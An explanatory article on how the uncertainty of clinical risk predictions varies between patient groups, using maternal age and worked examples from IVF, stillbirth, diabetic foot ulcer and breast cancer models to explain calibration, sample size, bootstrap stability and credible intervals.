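# How the uncertainty of clinical risk predictions differs between patient groups, with maternal age as the main example

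## What it means for a model to be uncertain about a group of patients

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learned rule that estimates a patient's risk of a health outcome from their characteristics. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a later event, such as a heart attack within ten years or a live birth after fertility treatment. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of new models appear each year. Most of them give a single figure, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

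How firmly the data support a predicted risk can vary a great deal from one patient to the next. Developers may build a model from records of two million pregnant women in their twenties and a few hundred in their fifties, yet the model returns a risk for both in the same format. Maternal age is a good running example because pregnancies after 40 are uncommon, and they are often the ones for which doctors and patients most want a reliable number.

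### From a sample of patients to a risk

Researchers start from a development sample, a set of patients whose characteristics and outcomes they know. They choose predictors, such as age, blood pressure and number of earlier births, and fit a rule that links these to the outcome. A doctor can then enter a new patient's values and get a predicted risk.

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. To estimate a woman's risk of it at 11 to 14 weeks, a widely used screening algorithm combines her characteristics with her blood pressure, the blood flow in the arteries of her womb and the level of placental proteins in her blood. *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening* (Mureșan, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) audits a Romanian clinic where doctors recommend nightly aspirin if the estimated risk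 exceeds 1 in 100, a cut-off known as a risk threshold. Until October 2023 the clinic's threshold was 1 in 150, so a woman with a risk of 1 in 120 would have got the recommendation before the change but not after it.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction studies, defines two properties of a model's performance, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. Researchers usually express it as the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match what happens. For example, about a fifth of the patients who get a risk of 20% should have the outcome. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Halving every estimated risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking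 of patients would stay the same. In *Machine learning-enabled maternal risk assessment for women with pre-eclampsia (the PIERS-ML model)*, a new model reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the regression model then in use. Its calibration was still imperfect on a formal test, and the developers chose to sort women into broad risk groups.

### Whose risk is it?

Discrimination and calibration are both properties of groups. Nobody can check a predicted risk of 20% for a single patient, because she either has the outcome or does not. The risk itself is also a property of a group. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines an individual's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. The paper adds that truly individual risks do not exist, because every patient belongs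 to endlessly many groups and the event has a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

A patient's estimated risk can depend heavily on which group she is placed in. *Risk factors for antepartum stillbirth and the influence of maternal age* (Gordon, Raynes-Greenow and colleagues, 2013) reports on births in New South Wales between 2002 and 2006. Among women aged 40 or over, the risk of stillbirth after 40 weeks of pregnancy was 2.2 per 1,000 ongoing pregnancies. Within that group, it was 4.05 for women expecting a first baby and 1.42 for those who had given birth before. A woman of 41 in her first pregnancy belongs to both the full group and the first-baby group, so 2.2 and 4.05 each correctly describe a group she is in. The narrower group resembles her more closely but provides less evidence. Its estimate comes from 6 stillbirths in 1,481 pregnancies,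 which gives a standard 95% interval of about 1.5 to 8.8 per 1,000.

Changing which other variables a model includes can even reverse a comparison between age groups. Sarnak, Stolte and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating the link between maternal age and stillbirth risk*, analysed 18.3 million US births and stillbirths. When age was the only variable in the model, mothers under 20 had a 25% higher stillbirth hazard than women aged 20 to 24. Adjusting for race and ethnicity, earlier births and the sex of the fetus reduced the excess to 6%. After further adjustment for education and local deprivation, the younger mothers' hazard was 9% lower. For women aged 40 and over, the same steps raised the hazard ratio from 1.67 to 2.11 and then to 3.02.

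People explain a predicted risk by referring to different groups of patients. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* interprets a 30% risk of cancer as 30 malignancies among 100 women *with that predicted risk*, whereas the wording that Riley and colleagues suggest for a consultation refers to 100 people *with the same characteristics*. A model might give the same risk to healthy women of 43 and to women of 27 with diabetes, and that risk could be too low for one group and too high for the other but correct for the two combined. Good calibration across all patients therefore doesn't show that the risks are right for women over 40.

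### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.3 risk of dying within five years, and the 0.3 is exactly right. Thirty in 100 such patients will die in that time, but the prediction doesn't identify which ones. This uncertainty about who will have the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even when the risk is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the 0.3 itself, which comes from limited data or limited knowledge.

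How much of the uncertainty looks like chance depends on which predictors the model uses. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live birth using data from 7,773 egg collections for IVF at a hospital in Nanning, China. Their machine-learned model had an AUC of 0.693 when it used only facts available before treatment, and a version that also used information about the embryos had an AUC of 0.761. Some of the uncertainty that looked like pure chance before treatment was therefore due to information that wasn't available yet.

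The CRASH calculator, for patients with head injuries, is one of the few clinical risk tools that show epistemic uncertainty to the user. For a hypothetical 54-year-old discussed by Riley and colleagues, it gives a risk of 0.59 of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.477 to 0.693. A narrower interval would make the risk more certain, but it would not show what will happen to the patient. Even if the risk were exactly 0.59, 41 in 100 such patients would survive six months without severe disability. The width of the interval indicates how much evidence supports the estimate. Here every value in the interval means a high risk. If the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891, a doctor could reasonably wonder whether the model was useful for this patient.

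An interval like this one reflects only part of the epistemic uncertainty, though. Barreñada and colleagues divide the whole into three:

- **Sampling uncertainty** arises because developers work from a finite sample. A second sample of the same size from the same population would give a somewhat different model. (Their own term is "estimation uncertainty".)
- **Specification uncertainty** comes from not knowing the right form of the model or the right predictors. Regression or decision trees? A straight line for age, or a curve?
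- **Applicability uncertainty** is doubt about using the model in another place or time, or with data that people measured or defined differently.

Writers use the same terms for different kinds of uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues use "model uncertainty" only for specification uncertainty, while many others use it for all epistemic uncertainty, which is also its meaning in the chapters that follow. Riley and colleagues use "epistemic" mainly for the effect of sampling. The CRASH interval reflects sampling uncertainty, with the form of the equation taken as given.

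Barreñada and colleagues tried to measure how much such an interval leaves out, using models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 real patients, then combined 33 ways of specifying the model, 6 ways of defining or completing the data, and 3 hospitals as the source of patients, which made 594 combinations. They ran each combination on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models and as many risk estimates for each of the 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger samples, for which they had to generate synthetic patients. For each patient they recorded the range that held the middle 95% of her estimates, and the share of models that differed from the majority on whether her risk reached 10%, a common threshold for this decision.

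| Patients in each development sample | Average 95% range, sampling only | Average 95% range, all sources | Models in the minority, sampling only | Models in the minority, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the sampling uncertainty but barely reduced the rest. The average AUC, the usual measure of performance, stayed at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect the disagreement over individual patients.

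The exact sizes of these ranges should be treated with some caution. More than a third of these tumours were malignant, and the ranges would be much smaller for an outcome as rare as stillbirth. Some of the 59,400 models were also of no clinical use in the test patients, and a competent evaluation might have excluded them, which would narrow the ranges. However, the researchers think they understated the problem because they never varied the six predictors. Either way, the risk can still be quite uncertain when a large sample gives a narrow interval.

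### Four claims in one sentence

All this makes a sentence like "the model is less certain for women over 40" hard to interpret. It could mean any of the following:

1. Their outcomes are harder to foresee.
2. The interval around each woman's risk is wider.
3. The risks are systematically wrong for them.
4. The model's accuracy in that group is poorly known.

Whether outcomes are harder to predict for older women depends on the outcome. A yes-or-no event is least predictable when its risk is near one half. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon, 2023) describes an updated British IVF model in which a woman of 30 with two years of infertility has a 41% chance of a live birth from her first complete cycle of treatment. At 40 the chance is 14%. Predicting no birth for every woman would therefore be wrong for 41% of the younger women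 and 14% of the older ones. IVF outcomes are harder to predict for the 30-year-olds, even though their age is nearer the average in the data behind the model. Stillbirth is very slightly harder to predict for older women, because their risk is further from zero. In the Australian figures, the risk beyond 40 weeks of pregnancy is 0.85 per 1,000 for women under 40 and 2.2 per 1,000 for women above that age.

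A **wider interval** means that there is less evidence about the risk. *BART with Targeted Smoothing* (Starling, Murray and colleagues, 2018) modelled stillbirth risk week by week in late pregnancy, using US records from 2004 and 2005. Of about 4.55 million pregnancies, 115,020 were in women aged 40 to 49 and 339 in women aged 50 or more. The intervals were noticeably wider for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics. Because the width depends on how rare the combination is, for reasons the next chapter explains, a healthy woman of 41 need not have a wider interval than a woman of 23 with both diabetes and hypertension. The outcome can still be easy to predict when the interval is wide. Stillbirth affected 1.58 in 1,000 of the pregnancies in this dataset, and a live birth is by far the most likely result even for a woman whose exact risk is very uncertain.

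Predicted risks can be systematically wrong even when sampling uncertainty is tiny. The original British IVF model was based on 113,873 women treated between 1999 and 2008. When Ratna and colleagues applied it to 91,035 women treated from 2010 to 2016, its predictions were almost exactly right on average. However, its low predictions were too low and its high predictions too high, with a calibration slope of 0.74 instead of the ideal 1. Age explained most of the variation in the predictions, so the low ones will have gone largely to older women, whose chances the model would therefore have understated. This conclusion about older women is an inference, because the slope is a single number for all ages.

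This is applicability uncertainty. IVF practice had changed, with more frozen embryos and fewer double transfers. The national registry had also stopped recording two of the predictors, so the researchers had to fill them in statistically, which may account for some of the error. The model's overall calibration slope was still known precisely, with a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.76.

The opposite situation, where **accuracy is poorly known**, is common in small studies. *AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos* reports wide intervals for discrimination within each age group and does not check calibration by age because the groups were too small. The models might be excellent or useless for women over 40.

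Fu and colleagues tested the Nanning IVF model on 303 egg collections from women over 40. The average prediction was 8.3% and the observed live birth rate was 9.2%, so there was no sign of a large systematic error. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, was 0.081, against 0.219 for women under 35. Lower is better, so the older women's outcomes were much easier to predict. Little of this was due to the model's skill, since predicting 9.2% for every woman over 40 would have scored about 0.084. There is also limited evidence on whether the model can tell which of these women will have a baby. The AUC was 0.712, with an interval from 0.604 to 0.805, based on roughly 28 births.

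## Why predictions are less precise for some groups

Sampling uncertainty is the easiest part of epistemic uncertainty to calculate. For one widely used type of model, a short formula gives it for each patient. The formula also shows why a model's predictions can be more precise for some patients than for others. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) use it in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* to calculate, before data collection, how many patients a study will need.

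### The variance of one prediction

The formula is for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression works with the log-odds of the risk p, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), written logit p. A risk of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94. For a patient with predictor values x₁, x₂ and so on, the model is:

logit p = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

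If x is the row of numbers (1, x₁, x₂, …) and β is the column of coefficients, then the right-hand side is the product xβ.

Developers choose the coefficients that make the outcomes in the development sample as probable as possible. The more sharply this probability drops as the coefficients move away from their best values, the more precisely the data determine them, because fewer other values fit almost as well. Fisher's information measures this sharpness. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in the third part of the same series, describe the "unit" information, I, as the average contribution of one observation. In logistic regression a patient contributes p(1 − p) x′x, where x′ is the row x turned into a column, so x′x is a square table of products. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the risk p is one half, where a small change in the log-odds changes the risk most.

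A sample of n patients supplies n times I. The variance of the estimated coefficients is the inverse of that total, I⁻¹/n. Since a prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients, with the patient's own values as weights, its variance is:

var(logit p) = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error. Researchers calculate a 95% uncertainty interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the predicted log-odds and converting both ends back into risks. If they repeated the whole study many times, with the same sample size, predictors and type of model, about 95% of the intervals would contain the patient's true risk, provided the model has the right form.

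The sample size n affects the width in the same way for every patient. Four times as many patients would halve the standard error. Differences in width between patients come from x, which describes how unusual the patient is, and from I, which depends on the mix of patients and on how common the outcome is.

### Rare outcomes

With no predictors, I is p(1 − p), and the variance is 1/(n p(1 − p)). For a rare outcome, this is close to 1 divided by the expected number of events. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves more generally that when an outcome is rare, the error in the coefficients shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, however many patients there are.

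For example, the US stillbirth records that Starling and colleagues analysed cover millions of pregnancies but only 7,175 stillbirths, so for estimating stillbirth risk the sample size is effectively in the thousands. At the average rate, women in their forties would have had about 180 of those stillbirths, and the few hundred women aged 50 or more would have had about 0.5. Even at three times that rate, the oldest group would have had only one or two.

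A rare outcome can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose 10,000 pregnancies each have a 5% risk of a complication. About 500 women would have it, and the formula gives an interval from 46 to 54 per 1,000. For stillbirth, at 1.58 per 1,000, the same number of pregnancies would include about 16 cases, and the interval would run from 0.97 to 2.59 per 1,000. The stillbirth interval is only about a fifth as wide in absolute terms, but its upper limit is 2.7 times its lower limit, compared with 1.2 times for the more common complication.

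This happens because a small change in the log-odds changes the risk, p, by p(1 − p) times as much. The 95% interval for the risk is therefore roughly 3.92 × p(1 − p) × the standard error of the log-odds wide. When the risk is near zero, p(1 − p) is tiny, so even a very uncertain log-odds can give a narrow range of risks. Interval widths should therefore be compared with care between age groups whose risks differ. This problem doesn't arise in a linear model of a measured quantity such as birth weight, because precision there does not depend on the predicted value, as Whittle and colleagues point out.

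### The same risk at every age

A constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies can isolate the effect of scarce data. The cohort has the same age distribution as the US stillbirth records, excluding the very small group aged 50 or more, and every woman has the same 5% risk of a complication. The outcome is then equally unpredictable at every age, so any difference between the intervals comes from the amount of data.

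The table shows the formula's results for two models. One estimates the log-odds separately for each age band. The other codes the bands as −1, 0, 1 and 2 and assumes that the log-odds follow a straight line across them.

| Age | Women | Expected events | 95% interval, bands estimated separately | 95% interval, straight line in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 993 | 50 | 0.038–0.065 | 0.042–0.060 |
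| 20–29 | 5,273 | 264 | 0.044–0.056 | 0.046–0.055 |
| 30–39 | 3,481 | 174 | 0.043–0.058 | 0.044–0.057 |
| 40–49 | 253 | 13 | 0.029–0.085 | 0.040–0.063 |

When the model treats each age band separately, the estimate for women in their forties uses data from only the 253 women in that band, not the other 9,747. The variance of this estimate is 1/(253 × 0.0475), where 0.0475 is p(1 − p) at a risk of 5%. The interval for women in their forties is nearly five times as wide as the one for women in their twenties, although the model gives both groups the same risk.

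The straight line more than halves the width of the interval for women in their forties. With z for a woman's age code, the general formula becomes:

var(logit p) = (1/475) × (1 + (z − 0.30)² / 0.46)

The 475 is 10,000 × 0.0475, and 0.30 and 0.46 are the mean and variance of the age codes. The second term in the bracket grows with the square of the distance from the mean age code. The bracket is 1.2 for women in their twenties and 7.3 for women in their forties. The size of a woman's own age band no longer limits precision directly, but predictions are still less precise for rare ages because they are far from most of the data.

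The straight line gives more precise predictions than the separate bands from the same data because it has two coefficients to estimate instead of four. Averaged over all 10,000 women, this exactly halves the variance of the log-odds. The variance falls by a little over a third for women in their twenties, but by more than four-fifths for women in their forties.

The line's estimate for women in their forties depends mostly on data from younger women. Their estimated log-odds are close to 1.25 times the observed log-odds for women in their thirties, plus 0.18 times the observed log-odds in their own age group, minus 0.06 times those for women in their twenties, minus 0.38 times those for women under 20. The last two weights are negative because a higher rate among the youngest women tilts the line, lowering it at the oldest ages.

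The result is as precise as if the data included about 1,370 women in their forties instead of 253. This precision depends on the assumption that the log-odds change by the same amount from one age band to the next. The assumption is true in the constructed cohort because the risk is the same at every age. If the real risk climbed steeply after 40, the interval would be just as narrow but could exclude the true risk.

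### Unusual combinations of predictors

With several predictors, a patient can be unusual even when each of her characteristics is fairly common. The clearest worked example comes from diabetes care. Chappell, Crawford and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a clinical prediction rule*, combined four studies with 8,255 patients, of whom 430 developed a foot ulcer within two years. Their model uses three signs: loss of feeling when a clinician presses a thin filament against the foot, at least one missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

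logit p = −3.81 + 1.11 × (loss of feeling) + 0.70 × (missing pulse) + 1.95 × (previous ulcer or amputation)

Riley and colleagues asked how precise the predicted risks would be if a team rebuilt this model with 453 new patients, about 27 of whom would be expected to get an ulcer. The intervals have an average width of 0.08 but range from 0.03 to 0.42. Patients with a missing pulse have an average width of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for everyone else.

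Three yes-or-no signs divide patients into eight groups. The table below shows the risk for each group, calculated from the published equation, with standard errors and intervals calculated from the variance formula and the share of patients in each group.

| Signs present | Share of patients | Risk | Standard error of the log-odds | 95% interval with 453 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.01–0.04 |
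| Missing pulse | 17.7% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.02–0.09 |
| Loss of feeling | 11.5% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Loss of feeling, missing pulse | 6.2% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Previous ulcer | 2.0% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05–0.30 |
| Missing pulse, previous ulcer | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.10–0.48 |
| Loss of feeling, previous ulcer | 3.2% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.17–0.52 |
| All three | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.28–0.70 |

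("Previous ulcer" includes a previous amputation.)

Riley and colleagues mislabel one of these groups. They attribute the 0.49 risk, with its interval from 0.28 to 0.70, to the rarest combination, which is a missing pulse and a previous ulcer but normal feeling. The equation gives that combination a risk of 0.24 and gives patients with all three signs the risk of 0.49. The numbers are sound, since the table reproduces the published averages for patients with and without a missing pulse.

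However, the correction changes the explanation. Patients with all three signs have the widest interval in probability because their risk is close to one half, even though the rarest patients have the most uncertain log-odds, with a standard error of 0.55.

The standard errors depend on how risk factors occur together as well as on how rare a group is. Among patients with a previous ulcer, 62% have also lost feeling, compared with 19% of other patients. Patients with a previous ulcer and normal feeling go against this pattern, and the data are less informative about them, so the two groups with that profile have the largest standard errors in the table.

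Most of the difference in width between 0.14 and 0.06 arises because patients with a missing pulse have higher risks, and so a larger p(1 − p). Weaker evidence about these patients explains a small part of it, since their average standard error is only about an eighth larger, at 0.43 against 0.38.

### A minority without much of a penalty

Patients with a missing pulse make up 27% of the foot ulcer population. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) covers a minority of almost the same size, premenopausal women with breast cancer. The planned model predicts recurrence within five years in women who take tamoxifen for oestrogen-sensitive cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Its predictors are age, tumour size and grade, the number of affected nodes and menopausal status. The researchers based the mix of patients on 220 women in an earlier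 German study, 26% of them premenopausal, and calculated the precision they could expect from a new sample of 920.

The average interval width would be 0.14 for premenopausal women and 0.13 for postmenopausal women, and the average error in the estimated risk would be 0.032 and 0.027, respectively. The misclassification probability is the share of a woman's uncertainty distribution that lies on the other side of a risk threshold from her true risk. At a threshold of 20%, which might guide a decision about chemotherapy, it averages 0.059 before menopause and 0.030 after. The premenopausal figure is about twice as high, even though the interval widths are nearly equal, because misclassification also depends on how many women have a risk close to the threshold.

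The researchers consider these differences too small to raise an important concern about fairness, and the widths support this view. The minority makes up about a quarter of the sample of 920, or about 240 women, and shares the model's other coefficients with the majority. Being in a minority reduces precision much more when the group is a few per cent of the sample and has its own coefficient, as with the women in their forties. The example takes the German study's mix of patients and the assumed strength of each predictor as given, so its figures are forecasts of precision that nobody has yet observed in a new cohort.

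### How many patients are enough?

Developers have usually chosen sample sizes with the whole population in mind. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), current calculations find the sample size needed to reach a target level of expected performance, and researchers have only recently extended them to individual risks. The minimum of 453 patients in the foot ulcer example comes from the calculations without this extension. It is enough to estimate the average risk precisely and to limit overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample that don't hold for other patients.

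To get a width of 0.1 or less for every patient, Riley and colleagues calculate that the study would need 9,126 patients, about 20 times the minimum. The total is this high because of the group with a risk of 0.49. Those patients may not need such a narrow interval, because Chappell and colleagues suggest preventive treatment from a risk of about 6%, and an interval from 0.28 to 0.70 is entirely above that. With this threshold in mind, Riley and colleagues regard 453 patients as adequate. Patients whose only sign is loss of feeling have a risk of 0.063, which is so close to the threshold that only an extremely large study could show which side of it they are on.

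The number of patients needed depends on the treatment threshold. If treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, doctors might reserve it for risks above 20%. The patients of concern would then be those with a previous ulcer and no other sign, because their interval of 0.05 to 0.30 includes the new threshold. Narrowing that interval to a width of 0.15 would take 1,224 patients. Similarly, in the breast cancer example, the older criteria require 355 women, but 920 are needed to keep interval widths to 0.2 or less for women with a true risk of 0.3 or less.

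All these figures assume a plain logistic regression, or a similar equation for the time to an event, and a reasonably large sample. The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few events. With only 13 expected events among women in their forties, the interval in the constructed cohort is already rough. With half an expected event, most samples would contain none, and the log-odds of a zero risk are not finite.

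In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) recommend the formula for quick comparisons and simulation for checking the sample sizes that matter. They simulated the development of models that predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia from nine predictors, including maternal age. The average risk of complications was 0.68. For each method and sample size, they drew 1,000 development samples, built a model from each, and recorded how much the predicted risk varied across these models for each woman in a separate population of 100,000.

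With logistic regression, the intervals had an average width of 0.66 when the sample had 75 women and 0.25 when it had 456, close to what the square-root rule implies. Not all machine-learned models followed the rule. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average width of 0.57 with 75 women and 0.52 with 456 when the trees were deep. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, stayed at 0.88. With shallow trees and 456 women, the random forest had a narrower average width than logistic regression, 0.21, but a larger average error, 0.090 compared with 0.051. The simulated truth was a logistic equation, which favours logistic regression, so the ranking of methods might differ with real patients, but a narrow interval could still be mistaken for an accurate one.

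Enlarging the whole study is an inefficient way to make predictions more precise for a small subgroup. In the constructed cohort, a separate estimate for women in their forties would need data from 5,273 of them to be as precise as the estimate for women in their twenties. At their usual share of pregnancies, the whole study would need about 208,000 women. Researchers can instead deliberately recruit more people from the small group, as Riley and colleagues suggest in the breast cancer paper. If the 10,000 pregnancies included 2,500 from each age band, every band would have an interval from 0.042 to 0.059, which is slightly less precise than before for women in their twenties but much more precise for women in their forties. Because the sample would no longer have the population's mix of ages, the developers would then have to recalibrate the model's overall risk to its intended patients,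 for instance by updating the intercept β₀.

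## How the uncertainty of a prediction is measured

The variance formula suits a logistic regression whose form the developers chose in advance. In practice, they often use the data to choose which predictors to keep, and methods such as random forests have no comparable formula. In these cases, the usual way to measure sampling uncertainty is to rebuild the model many times and see how much each patient's predicted risk changes.

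### Rebuilding the model

Fresh samples from the population would be ideal for this, but developers normally have only one sample. The bootstrap imitates new samples by redrawing patients from it. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out the procedure:

1. Build the model from the n patients in the development sample and record the risk it gives each of them.
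2. Draw n patients at random from the same sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times, and a little over a third will not appear at all.
3. Build a new model from this bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original development.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each patient in the original sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
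6. For each patient, find the range that holds the middle 95% of the new predictions.

Suppose that 13 of the 253 women in their forties in the constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies had the complication. One bootstrap sample might include 240 women in their forties with 9 complications, a rate of 3.8%, and the next might include 260 with 17, a rate of 6.5%. If the model estimates each age band separately, these rates are its predictions for women in their forties. Over hundreds of samples, the middle 95% of the rates would range from roughly 2.5% to 8%, which is close to the formula's interval.

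Developers who leave out part of the original process when they rebuild the model will usually underestimate the instability. Riley and Collins built a random forest with shallow trees from 752 heart attack patients, 53 of whom died within 30 days. The bootstrap predictions differed from the original ones by 0.019 on average. The researchers then tried a common variation, growing the forest from 452 of the patients and using the other 300 to correct its calibration. When they repeated the random split in every bootstrap sample, the average difference rose to 0.045. Most of this difference would not have appeared if they had left the split out of the bootstrap.

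The size of the sample matters even more. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used eight predictors to predict death within 30 days in the full dataset from which those 752 patients came, the GUSTO-I trial of 40,830 heart attack patients. With the full dataset, the bootstrap models gave patients with an original risk of 0.2 risks between about 0.15 and 0.25. With a development sample of only 500 patients, 35 of whom died, the range for such a patient was about 0 to 0.8.

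The AUC did not reflect this instability, as with the ovarian tumour models. It was 0.80 for the model fitted to the full dataset and 0.82 for the model fitted to 500 patients, and 95% of the bootstrap models from the small sample had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82.

Riley and Collins call the 95% range a "stability interval". They avoid "confidence interval" because that term implies the range is likely to contain the patient's true risk, and no fitted model is exactly true.

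### Four levels of stability

A model can be stable for a population as a whole but unstable for the individuals in it. Riley and Collins therefore distinguish four levels of stability, which they illustrate with a simulated population. Half the people in it have the outcome, which is related to one predictor and unrelated to ten others. They drew 1,000 development samples of 100 people each and built a model from each sample with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops some predictors. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 other people.

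| Level | What should change little between models | Result with 100 people per development sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | The mean prediction for the population | Between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of models |
| Risk distribution | The spread of predictions from low to high | Clearly different shapes, with varying calibration |
| Subgroup | The mean prediction for a group | Mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 for people with low values of the real predictor |
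| Individual | The prediction for one person | From 0.14 to 0.85 for someone with a true risk of about 0.5 |

In this population, 385 people are enough to estimate the average risk to within 0.05. With that many people, the calibration curves were also fairly stable, but the estimated risks for individuals still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the estimates for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be about 0.1 too high or too low.

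Comparisons between age groups usually concern the third level. Stability at this level doesn't guarantee stability for each woman, because errors for different women can cancel out in the group's average. For example, the average predicted risk for women in their forties might be 5% every time the developers rebuild a model, while the predicted risk for a 43-year-old woman with hypertension varies between 4% and 15%.

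### Average error and misclassification

The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, reduces the spread of one patient's predictions to a single number. If the original model gives the risk p̂ and the B bootstrap models give p̂₁, p̂₂ and so on up to p̂_B, then:

MAPE = (|p̂₁ − p̂| + |p̂₂ − p̂| + … + |p̂_B − p̂|) / B

For example, suppose a patient's original risk is 0.10 and four bootstrap models give 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16. The absolute differences from the original risk are 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, so the MAPE, which is their average, is 0.03. A real calculation would use at least 200 models.

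A subgroup's MAPE is the average over its members. Riley and Collins report a MAPE of 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men, using a lasso model built from the 752 heart attack patients. They consider the difference small and suggest it arises because the model gives women slightly higher risks, with an odds ratio of 1.15. But at such low risks, that odds ratio would raise the MAPE by only about 15%, and the women's MAPE is nearly 60% higher than the men's. Most of the difference probably comes from something else, such as the women's other risk factors or a smaller number of women in the sample.

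MAPE calculated from a bootstrap measures how far the rebuilt models' predictions are, on average, from the original model's prediction. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the error in a patient's predicted risk, because nobody knows the true risk. If the original model and all the rebuilt ones understate the risk of women over 40 by the same amount, the MAPE for these women can be close to zero. In simulations and sample size planning, researchers choose the true risk, so they can measure how far predictions are from it instead.

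For models that guide a treatment decision, the misclassification probability from the breast cancer example can be more useful. In a bootstrap, it is the proportion of new models that classify the patient differently from the original model. Riley and Collins call this the "classification instability index". In the heart attack model developed from 500 patients, with a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

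With logistic regression, the probability is calculated from the number of standard errors between the patient's log-odds and the threshold's. In the foot ulcer example, patients whose only sign is a previous ulcer have log-odds of −1.86, with a standard error of 0.52. A threshold of 6% has log-odds of −2.75, which is 1.7 standard errors lower, so about 4% of the distribution of their estimated log-odds lies below it. A threshold of 20% is 0.9 standard errors higher than their log-odds, so about 18% of the distribution lies above it.

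Averages for a subgroup weight each type of patient by how common it is. The table compares foot ulcer patients with and without a missing pulse, for a development sample of 453. The first two rows come from Riley and colleagues, and the other two follow from the published equation and the standard errors in the previous chapter.

| Average for the subgroup | Missing pulse | No missing pulse |
|---|---|---|
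| Width of the 95% interval | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| MAPE | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Misclassification probability, threshold 6% | 13% | 7% |
| Misclassification probability, threshold 20% | 3% | 1% |

MAPE adds little information beyond the interval width here, because it is about a fifth of the width for any roughly bell-shaped distribution. Misclassification again depends mainly on which patients have a risk near the threshold. Among patients without a missing pulse, the average chance of misclassification is 7%, and nearly all of it comes from the roughly one in six whose only sign is loss of feeling. These patients have a risk of 0.063 and a 45% chance of misclassification, so the average describes almost everyone in the subgroup poorly.

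### A probability distribution for each risk

The bootstrap shows how much predictions would vary between samples. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability of each possible value of the risk, given the one sample the developers have.

The developers start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the coefficients are before they see the data. They multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes under each set of coefficients, and rescale the result to get the posterior distribution. Each set of coefficients gives a patient a particular risk, so the posterior distribution of the coefficients also determines a posterior distribution of the patient's risk. The range that holds the middle 95% of this second distribution is a 95% credible interval. If the model and the prior are right, there is a 95% probability that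 the patient's risk is in this range. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

For logistic regression, a flat prior, which favours no coefficient value over any other, gives approximately the same interval as the variance formula. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) give the example of Sam, a 61-year-old with a heart attack. They fitted their model to 500 of the GUSTO-I patients, 27 of whom died. Sam's 95% credible interval is 0.011 to 0.085 with a flat prior, and 0.019 to 0.099 with a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero by an amount determined by the data. The choice of prior can matter with so few deaths, and would matter less in a larger sample.

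The posterior distribution also affects which single number to report. With the flat prior, the ordinary prediction for Sam is 0.032, but the posterior mean is 0.036. The mean is higher because the true risk can be further above a low prediction than below it. Sadatsafavi and Riley argue that doctors should compare the mean with the treatment threshold, because the expected benefit of treatment rises in a straight line with the risk. Sam's estimated risk ranged from 0.032 to 0.050 across the methods they tried, so some estimates were below a plausible threshold of 0.04 and others were above it.

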